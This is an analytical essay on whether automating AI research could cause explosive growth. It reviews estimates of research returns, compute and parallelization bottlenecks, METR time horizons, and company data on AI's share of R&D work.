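The calculations so far have kept compute fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better software helps design better chips, which run more AI researchers. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research.

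Feedback loops that are too weak to accelerate progress on their own can do so together. Suppose that r is 0.7 for software and 0.5 for hardware, and that AI does all the research in both. A 1% increase in cumulative research then makes software 0.7% more efficient and chips 0.5% more efficient. The AI workforce depends on the product of the two, so it grows by about 1.2%, and progress accelerates. More generally, Davidson and colleagues find that growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns.

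According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, growth explodes if every dollar the economy spends on running AI models eventually returns more than a dollar of output. Without automation, capital has diminishing returns because each extra machine needs a person to work with it. AI changes this to the extent that it lets capital do the person's job too.

In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth becomes infinite within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate do not change the conclusion if automation spreads through the remaining tasks quickly enough. But as Chan and colleagues point out, nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation or how much they would slow things down.

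I put more weight on the general condition than on the six years. The date is an asymptote of the kind Ord questions, and his objection is stronger here because the hardware loop runs through factories that take years to build. The result does show that a low r for software does not by itself rule out an explosion. The explosion might only have to wait for chips, and so proceed only as fast as factories can be built.

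The economic loop would also relieve scarcity sooner than a software intelligence explosion might. It requires AI to raise output in the rest of the economy, so some of the benefits would arrive along the way, although money reinvested in chips and research couldn't be spent on other needs, such as hospitals.

### How many researchers can work at once

Jones's λ accounts for duplicated effort but sets no limit on the speed of research. In the equation, with λ at 0.5, a million times as many researchers always make research a thousand times faster. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that adding researchers can't always speed up research this way. No number of today's engineers, with today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements,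 install them and test them, probably several times.

In ordinary production, doing the same thing twice can double the output, as when twice as many bakeries bake twice as much bread. But two copies of the same scientific paper are worth no more than one, so extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results.

Trammell calls the technology for using researchers in parallel "parallelization technology". Examples include a simulator that lets engineers test many factory layouts at once and the software that Anthropic has developed for coordinating teams of AI agents. In his model, the amount of useful research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or this technology. He thinks researchers have usually been scarcer, which would explain why economists could ignore the technology. Automation could very quickly make the technology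 scarcer instead.

The outcome depends on how fast the parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with the growth of the AI workforce, the standard result holds. If it lags behind the workforce but improves faster than technology in general, an explosion still occurs, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate, but growth then stops accelerating.

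AI research has two obstacles of this kind. The first is that parts of an experiment have to happen in order, since each step of a training run starts from the result of the last. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only faster chips or better methods shorten any one of them. The second is coordination, because a million AI researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results, and spread themselves across the promising ideas. This should be easier for AI than for people, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can read each other's experiment logs without years of training. Trammell therefore expects a large jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together, but there would still be a limit, and raising it further would take more research.

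In his model, self-improvement on fixed compute still fails to explode if r is below 1, but it may or may not explode if r is above 1. An estimate of r above 1 is therefore weaker evidence for an explosion than usually thought, while an estimate below 1 is still as strong a reason to expect none.

Trammell still thinks that automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion, and he mentions ways AI could speed up research besides adding more researchers. Each system can become more intelligent, and AI systems presumably won't leave to found rival companies. Developers could also make the systems' thinking more varied than people's. At present they think too much alike, and he remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Almost no one has studied how much the limits on parallel work would slow AI research.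 He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for the same length of time, to see when extra agents stop helping.

### Many weak researchers and one strong one

Most of these models leave out how AI becomes good enough to do all the research. They also leave out the compute researchers need to test ideas, whose scarcity Whitfill and Wu study, and they treat λ and β as constant. Chan and colleagues observe that economists have checked equations like these against growth of a few per cent a year, far below what an explosion would involve, and that r must eventually drop below 1 as AI approaches physical limits. The equations also omit the possibility that people decide to stop the research.

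The most serious omission for the question of limited intelligence is in the step L = C × A. It counts AI researchers by the amount of work they do, so a system that is half as good at research counts as half as many researchers, and a developer can make up the difference by running twice as many copies. This is true of some work, such as copying out letters, where twice as many typists can make up for each being half as fast. But if nobody in a crowd can jump higher than one metre, a bigger crowd won't clear a two-metre bar. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that the standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

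Ord says that such a model describes an "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion", and that the intelligence explosion itself still needs to be modelled. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent and would presumably do so whenever that worked better. Treating it as a lower bound is reasonable if the first automated researchers are as good as human ones at every part of the job. If they are worse at something that adding more researchers can't make up for, such as judging which ideas are worth pursuing, the model could be too optimistic.

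The equation could also be too pessimistic. Chan and colleagues point out that if many mediocre researchers can't replace one brilliant one, then an improvement that makes mediocre AI researchers brilliant is worth far more than the equation implies. Progress might be slow while AI lacks some essential ability, then speed up sharply once AI gains it. A model that treats researchers' ability and numbers as interchangeable can't produce that pattern, so it can't settle whether weak early AI would delay an explosion.

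## Estimates from past AI progress

### Measuring r

If algorithmic efficiency and research input have both grown at steady rates, Jones's equation gives a simple way to estimate the returns to research effort:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research input

Algorithmic efficiency usually means how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. The growth rates are logarithmic, so 0.69 a year means doubling once a year and 1.39 means doubling twice a year.

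Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, apply this to OpenAI. They take the efficiency of language-model training to have grown at a continuous rate of 1.1 a year, or about threefold annually. OpenAI's staff grew at a rate of 0.85 a year after it released ChatGPT in November 2022. If staff are the only research input, r is 1.1 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.3. But OpenAI's spending on compute grew at a rate of 1.3 a year. If compute is given two-thirds of the weight and staff one-third, roughly their shares of research spending, research input grows at 1.15 a year and r falls to about 0.96. Estimates of r for the same company can therefore be above or below 1, depending on which inputs are counted.

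Their other method uses the number of papers published in a field as a stand-in for research effort. Tadepalli compares the results with other published values. These include a range from Eth and Davidson, who wrote Forethought's paper on automating AI R&D, and an estimate by Davidson and Houlden in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* In 2024, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated r for computer chess.

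| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eth and Davidson | several areas of software | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | reinforcement learning | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 |
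| Tadepalli | running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Ho and Whitfill's ranges are 90% intervals, while the ranges for chess and Tadepalli's own estimate are 95% intervals. Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend well below 1.

Paper counts miss ideas that come from other fields. For instance, language models use "residual connections", which draw heavily on work in computer vision. Company figures similarly leave out academic research. Ho and Whitfill think academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than company staff and compute, so including them would lower the estimated growth of research input and raise the estimate of r.

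They also have to assume that software has improved at a constant rate. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* casts some doubt on this, because the best score on Epoch's index of AI capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared.

Even an exact value of r would not determine how fast an explosion would go. Chan and colleagues estimate a tenfold speedup in about a year and a half. They average the values for Ho and Whitfill's three fields, getting a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Their first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. If λ and β were both half as large, r would be the same, but the tenfold speedup would take 32 months instead of 17. A λ of 1.40 is also suspicious, because duplicated effort should keep λ below 1.

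### When compute for experiments blocks an explosion

A value of r above 1 is enough for an explosion only if a growing AI workforce can make progress without a matching growth in compute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu express this through σ, which in their model is the elasticity of substitution between research labour and research compute. They assume that AI can fully replace human researchers and that compute is fixed. There are then three cases:

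- If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute well enough that the usual condition applies, and progress accelerates if r is above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, extra labour always helps, but less. If γ is the weight of compute in research, progress accelerates only if (1 − γ) × r is above 1.
- If σ is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on research input, however many AI researchers there are. Progress can then keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances.

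Whitfill and Wu find the exception in the last case implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

The ceiling on research input depends heavily on σ. If labour and compute have equal weight today, unlimited labour can double research input when σ is 0.5, but multiply it 32-fold when σ is 0.83. Forethought gets a speedup of about 30-fold from nearly the same assumption.

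In the middle case, the result depends on compute's share of research. Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of two-thirds, which divides every estimate of r by three, so even their 1.89 for language models falls to 0.63. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the weight is 0.45. With that weight, the 1.89 would fall only to 1.04, just enough for an explosion.

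Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how AI companies responded to changing prices. Compute and researchers are good substitutes if companies use much more compute per researcher when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Headcounts came from PitchBook, a business database, and training compute from Epoch AI. Wages came from financial statements, job postings and salary websites, and the price of compute from the cost of renting chips.

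They estimated σ using two measures of the compute input and got opposite answers. Using the raw amount of research compute, they estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Using the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, they estimated it at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

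The two answers differ because a unit of compute became cheaper while a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive. In both versions, wages made up a falling share of research spending. In the first, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute as it got cheaper, which is what happens when compute and staff are substitutes. In the second, the cost of each experiment rose faster than wages because training runs were growing so quickly, yet companies still spent a growing share on experiments, which suggests that they could not use staff instead. Better algorithms would not help in the second version, because they make experiments and full training runs cheaper in the same proportion.

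Neither estimate is reliable. Taking the size of training runs into account completely changed the estimate of σ, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input. The second estimate has a worse problem, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They set it at one-third of training compute for every company and every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This in effect assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed. Once the calculation controls for training compute, the research compute figures add no information, so the estimate depends entirely on headcounts and prices. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it could be badly wrong.

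Other evidence is just as mixed. The ratio of compute to labour in AI research has changed by orders of magnitude without halting progress, which counts against a very low σ. Tom Davidson of Forethought accepts this argument for raw compute but thinks it is weaker if the input that matters is near-frontier experiments. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. But Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments and might learn to do it better. A million AI researchers with time to spare might be good at designing experiments that need little compute, though nobody has tested this.

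### The ceiling set by tasks AI cannot do

Whitfill and Wu start from an AI that can replace human researchers completely. Tadepalli's model drops that assumption, so it can show how much weak AI would delay an explosion. AI research consists of many tasks, and AI can do a share of them, α (alpha). People have to do the rest. In this model, σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, or how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. If AI labour were unlimited, research output could still rise only to

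(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)) times the human-only level

Suppose AI can do 80% of the tasks, and the human researchers all move to the remaining 20%, which then get five times as much labour as before. If σ is 0, the task that gets the least work determines total output, so output is capped at 5 times the human level. If σ is 0.61, the cap rises to 5^(1/0.39), or about 62 times the human level, because the abundance of work on the automated tasks partly makes up for the shortage on the others.

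| Share of tasks AI can do | Cap if σ is 0 | Cap if σ is 0.61 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 | 6 |
| 80% | 5 | 62 |
| 90% | 10 | 366 |
| 99% | 100 | about 134,000 |

To allow a tenfold rise in research output, AI would have to do 90% of the tasks if σ is 0, but only 59% if σ is 0.61. Progress would speed up by less than output rises, because some effort would be duplicated. If λ is 0.5, a 62-fold rise in output would make progress about eight times faster. These figures are upper limits, and a developer without enough compute to run all those AI workers would stay below them.

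Nobody has estimated this σ. The value of 0.61 comes from an Epoch AI model of how automation would affect the economy, and Tadepalli considers anything from 0 to 0.83 possible.

There is also no complete list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli infers the growth of α from AI systems' time horizons. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that these had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. He then estimates how research work divides between short and long tasks, and concludes that each doubling of the time horizon shifts about 60% of the remaining human work to AI.

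At that rate, AI would go from doing half of the tasks to 90% of them in under eight months. However, Tadepalli attributes only 46% of the growth in time horizons to software. If compute stopped growing and software kept improving at its recent rate, the same change would take nearly 17 months. By this measure, limited ability would delay an explosion by a year or two.

But the estimate relies on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours, whereas a research project can last months. If Tadepalli fits the same curve to every task over one hour, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over only about 30% of the remaining work, and the 17 months become three and a half years. The 46% comes from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). Its model assumes that spending on compute also drives algorithmic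 progress, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. If that assumption is right, software would improve more slowly once compute stopped growing, and the delay would be even longer.

### Doing more tasks, and doing them more cheaply

In Tadepalli's model, an intelligence explosion requires AI both to take over more research tasks and to do them with less compute. If AI only needs less compute, the tasks that people still have to do limit the pace of research. If it only takes over more tasks, the developer has to spread the same chips over more kinds of work, so the total amount of AI labour does not increase.

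Each condition has its own version of r, and both have to be above 1:

- The capability returns are the number of times the ceiling doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Tadepalli's estimate is 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22, so each doubling of research raises the ceiling about 11-fold.
- The efficiency returns are the number of times AI labour per unit of compute doubles. His estimate is 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. This is efficiency growth of 0.92 a year divided by staff growth of 0.86.

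With the second figure, the model would produce no explosion if efficiency returns were just 7% lower, however quickly AI learned to do new tasks.

Tadepalli then ran the model 200,000 times, drawing the six uncertain inputs at random each time from ranges based on published evidence. The capability condition held in 85% of draws and the efficiency condition in 56%. Both held in 49% of draws, and these were the draws with an explosion. In another 37%, AI took over tasks quickly enough but did not become efficient quickly enough. The reverse happened in 7%, and both conditions failed in the remaining 7%.

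Tadepalli stresses that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion. He chose the ranges to cover the published estimates, and nobody knows how likely each value within them is. With a central estimate so close to the threshold and such wide uncertainty around it, a result near one-half was almost inevitable. The model also leaves out the need for compute to run experiments, which could prevent an explosion in draws that meet both conditions. It excludes full automation, since people always keep some share of the tasks. It would treat an AI with better research judgement than any human only as a more efficient worker, so it could also miss an explosion driven by superhuman judgement.

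Comparing the two conditions is more useful. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of draws. On this evidence, the main risk to a software intelligence explosion is that AI labour will not get cheaper fast enough as ideas get harder to find. Gaps in what AI can do would slow the early stages, but they seem to be closing faster than an explosion requires.

### Data, stubborn tasks and waiting time

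Chan and colleagues surveyed the evidence on the four frictions they identified. They think the evidence on diminishing returns favours an explosion, though it relies on limited data and simplified models. They call the evidence on compute mixed.

They group data with compute. On current trends, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. Developers have partly got around this shortage in mathematics and coding, where a model can make many attempts at a problem and learn from the ones that succeed. This method also suits AI research fairly well, because an AI agent can change training code and soon see whether the change helped. It suits biology less well, because the feedback may have to come from real-world experiments.

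There is hardly any evidence on the other two frictions. Tadepalli's estimates don't help much with tasks that resist automation, because he assumes that a task's length is the only obstacle. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which real research often lacks.

There is also no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training runs would delay progress. Developers could avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by finding ways to reach the same ability with less training, but it is unknown how much time either would save.

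Chan and colleagues conclude that there is a coherent path to an explosion that is consistent with the evidence. This conclusion is modest because two of the four frictions have barely been studied. They also judge that automation has not yet raised productivity enough for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

### Algorithmic progress and training compute

Most of these estimates rely on outsiders' guesses about how much compute companies use. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, released some of the company's own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most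 of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set new records. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), passes on a clarification that this total includes training after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

Kaplan adds that public estimates of this compute have typically been too high. If the errors are larger for recent models, outsiders have credited compute with some progress that came from better algorithms. Correcting this would raise estimates of efficiency growth, and therefore of r.

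But this doesn't show that progress would continue at the same rate on a fixed stock of chips. A model's training compute excludes the compute researchers used to discover its algorithms, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His figures are good evidence that final training runs did not have to be enormous, but much weaker evidence about whether a company could have found the same improvements with far fewer experiments.

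His data also show how much progress an efficiency estimate can miss if it covers only pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The difference came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model on tasks by reinforcing its successful attempts.

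Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models for the first time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Other measures of OpenAI's models did not speed up as much, so the faster fall in loss may not be the beginning of an intelligence explosion.

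The forum user gw offers an ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026): OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and unused compute almost at once. This explanation fits the timing well. It also shows how hard it is to estimate r from a short record, because improvements may reach a finished model long after researchers find them.

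### Why estimates of efficiency growth disagree

Efficiency growth accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's results, more than all the other inputs together. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

The table below converts published estimates into values of r by dividing each by staff growth of 0.86 a year. The comparison is rough because the estimates cover different periods, while the staff growth figure applies only to the years since late 2022.

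| What the estimate measures | Efficiency gain per year | Implied r |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training improvements that work at any scale, 2012–2023 | 1.09-fold | 0.1 |
| Training image classifiers | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Pretraining language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Running open models, 2024–2025 | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| Training, judged by many combined benchmarks | about 6-fold | 2.1 |
| Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 3.2–4.8 |

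Tadepalli pools the first four, giving half the weight to the cost of running models because that cost determines how many AI researchers a developer can run. The 6-fold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which puts the results of many tests on a single scale.

The lowest estimate differs from the others mainly in how it treats scale. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Tadepalli uses, retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, but found that only about 2.6-fold of it did not depend on the size of the training run. The rest came from innovations that help more as training runs grow, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If compute stopped growing, new innovations of this kind would have less chance to improve efficiency.

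Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this inflates r, but not by much if companies measure their progress every few months. In Davidson's invented example, a company trains a model in 2026 with three times as much compute as it used in 2025. Its old algorithms would have needed 3.3 times as much compute as the new ones to match the result. If the company removes the effect of scale by training with the new algorithms on only the 2025 amount of compute, the gain falls to 2.5-fold.

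An effect of this size cuts efficiency growth, measured in logarithms, by about a quarter, which would lower an r of 1.2 to 0.9. Davidson considers such an effect small, but many estimates of r are close to 1, so even a small bias can change the conclusion.

The highest estimate, from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), measures a different quantity from the others. It tracks how much less compute later models needed to match the ability of earlier ones, including improvements made after pretraining. A commenter on LessWrong, where the essay also appeared, objected that the result depends heavily on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, so later models could easily beat them on efficiency. The essay therefore gives a reasonable estimate of how quickly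 others can catch up with a leader whose algorithms are inefficient, but a poor estimate of how quickly the best algorithms improve.

Prices can mislead in a similar way. The price of a fixed level of performance from a language model has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Part of that fall comes from cheaper chips and changes in pricing, and part from spending more compute on training to get a model that is cheaper to run. A developer with a fixed stock of chips could not keep increasing its training compute in this way.

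### Data that would narrow the range

Companies could settle some of this with records they probably already have. The most useful figure would be how much compute their best models need each year to do the same research tasks equally well. Training new algorithms with the previous year's amount of compute, as in Davidson's comparison, would show how much of the progress depended on scale. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. With those figures, Whitfill and Wu would not have needed to assume that research compute was always one-third of training compute. Anthropic took a first step in September 2026 with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports how the company allocates its compute.

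Even with better records, the effects of staff, compute and algorithms would be hard to separate because all three grew together. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose experiments, such as giving groups of researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group discovers. If groups with a tenth of the compute found nearly as many useful improvements, compute would be a weak bottleneck. They also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. A full test would take as much compute as training a frontier model, so only a few companies could afford it.

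## Experiments and company records of AI doing AI research

Ho and Whitfill's proposed experiments would show how much AI research depends on compute. Researchers have already run other experiments that test how good AI is at research by comparing it with skilled people on the same work.

### Time horizons

The best-known comparison is METR's time horizon, which Tadepalli used to estimate how quickly AI takes over research tasks. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and uses the average time of the successful attempts as the task's length. An AI agent tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results to show how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

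A two-hour horizon therefore measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. The agent's chance of success can also be far from 50% on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

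METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and compared the growth rates on the old and new sets.

| Models released | Days per doubling, old tasks | Days per doubling, new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

Growth in the horizon looks faster when measured from a later starting date. In January 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours. That month, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year and gave it only a one-in-five chance of passing 40. In March, she called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). By November, the horizon was about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

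These long horizons are very uncertain. METR's January set had 31 tasks that were supposed to take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and had estimated the times for the rest. Cotra gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that its task set couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and has since added longer tasks.

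The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

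Even a steady doubling time may not mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems than 2-minute ones, but that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond that. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The horizons METR measured rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the rapid growth since 2023 came from crossing this easier range, which current models are well past.

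The larger problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than real research. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored their work.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with the horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this difference may come from the people used for comparison. METR's contractors start each task with no background, like a new hire, so a task that takes them a day might take an experienced employee an hour or two. A one-week horizon may therefore represent much less than a week of a senior researcher's work.

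### Developers working with AI

METR has also tested AI on real software projects. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, asked 16 developers to list 246 tasks from projects they knew well, then randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

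The tools are now far out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current AI. METR's later results, published in February 2026, suggested a speed-up. But by then many developers were unwilling to submit tasks they might have to do without AI. Those were probably the tasks on which AI helped most, so the new trial may have understated the benefit.

The developers' mistake about their own speed matters more today because companies still ask their staff how much AI helps them. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the survey's sample size and wording, and cited its own earlier research on how inaccurately people answer such questions.

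### AI agents on research problems

AI agents have done well on at least one research problem where they could measure their own progress. In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated weak-to-strong researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in which agents worked on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. This is a small-scale version of people supervising AI more capable than themselves. Chan and colleagues cite the work as a case of AI systems autonomously finding better solutions than human experts.

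This is good evidence that AI can do useful research, but people had already chosen the question, and a test could show how well each method worked. An agent could try a method, look at the score and try another. An agent that can make hundreds of attempts doesn't need especially good ideas, as long as the score is reliable and each attempt is cheap to run. Experiments on small models are cheap, but those on frontier models are much more expensive.

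AI can also do every stage of a research project at least passably. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu et al., 2026) describes a system that came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Passing review doesn't show that the paper was worth writing, though, and workshops generally accept more preliminary work than the conferences that host them.

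The best systems still can't solve some problems, even when the goal is clear. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people could solve in hours or days.

### Research judgement

METR has tested judgement more directly. For *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), it asked models to design new tests of AI ability, which is a large part of METR's own work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Many human researchers might also fail to design tests that METR's staff consider useful, so the scoring task is the fairer comparison, though it is further from AI research.

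Chan and colleagues cite some evidence on the other side, including work in which models were sometimes better than experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed, and Anthropic's finding that its models sometimes chose better next steps. These tasks are narrower than judging whether a research proposal is important. Researchers can measure whether an idea improved a benchmark, so they can train a model on thousands of past examples. Finding out whether a proposal is important may take years, and people may never agree.

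This difference may explain why judgement has lagged behind coding, where reinforcement learning gets a signal of success within seconds. Nobody has shown whether judgement will improve slowly until developers find a better way to train it, or improve as a by-product of training on longer projects.

### What the companies report

Chan and colleagues report figures from Anthropic that show very fast automation. AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. AI completed 1% of R&D work on its own, with only broad human supervision, in March 2026 and 26% by August.

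The code figure counts only code that Anthropic accepted, so it excludes the AI's rejected attempts. It also excludes the time people spent explaining what they wanted and checking the results. It counts a routine script and a new training method the same way, and it may include code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

The 26% is closer to the right input for a growth model, because it covers R&D work rather than code alone and counts only work that AI does mostly on its own. But it leaves out the possibly large amount of help AI gives with the other 74%. It also doesn't show whether that 74% is work that AI will soon take over or decisions that AI makes badly.

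Chan and colleagues report that the best systems can now do AI R&D tasks that take experts hours or days, compared with seconds in 2023. Part of their evidence is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). Task length measures what AI can do, not how much of the research it does. OpenAI published more data on its internal work in a follow-up that November. According to Naam, the length of task that its AI could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend.

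OpenAI has also said that "practically all parts of the company" use AI assistance, but this doesn't show how much the assistance helps. Tadepalli complains that companies report different statistics and that it is unclear which ones matter for predicting an intelligence explosion.

### Why a lot of automation can bring a small speed-up

Suppose AI does 26% of the research work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace. The same staff then finish a project in 74% of the time it used to take, which makes them 1.35 times as fast.

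The code figure is compatible with an even smaller speed-up. If researchers used to spend 30% of their time writing code and AI now writes 80% of that code, they save 24% of their time, which is a speed-up of 1.32 times. If they spend a third of the saved time checking the AI's work, the speed-up falls to 1.19 times.

Limited compute reduces the gain further, because researchers who write code twice as fast soon have twice as many experiments waiting for chips. Doubling useful labour while compute stays the same raises research input by only 46%, if compute has Greenblatt's weight of 0.45 and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and compute is 1.

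Automating a task makes a larger difference when fewer tasks remain. If the remaining tasks can't be replaced, going from 10% to 20% automation raises the greatest possible speed-up only from 1.11 to 1.25, while going from 80% to 90% doubles it. A modest speed-up today is therefore weak evidence that later automation will also have modest effects.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on the actual speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

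Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's index of capabilities since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate was 1.4.

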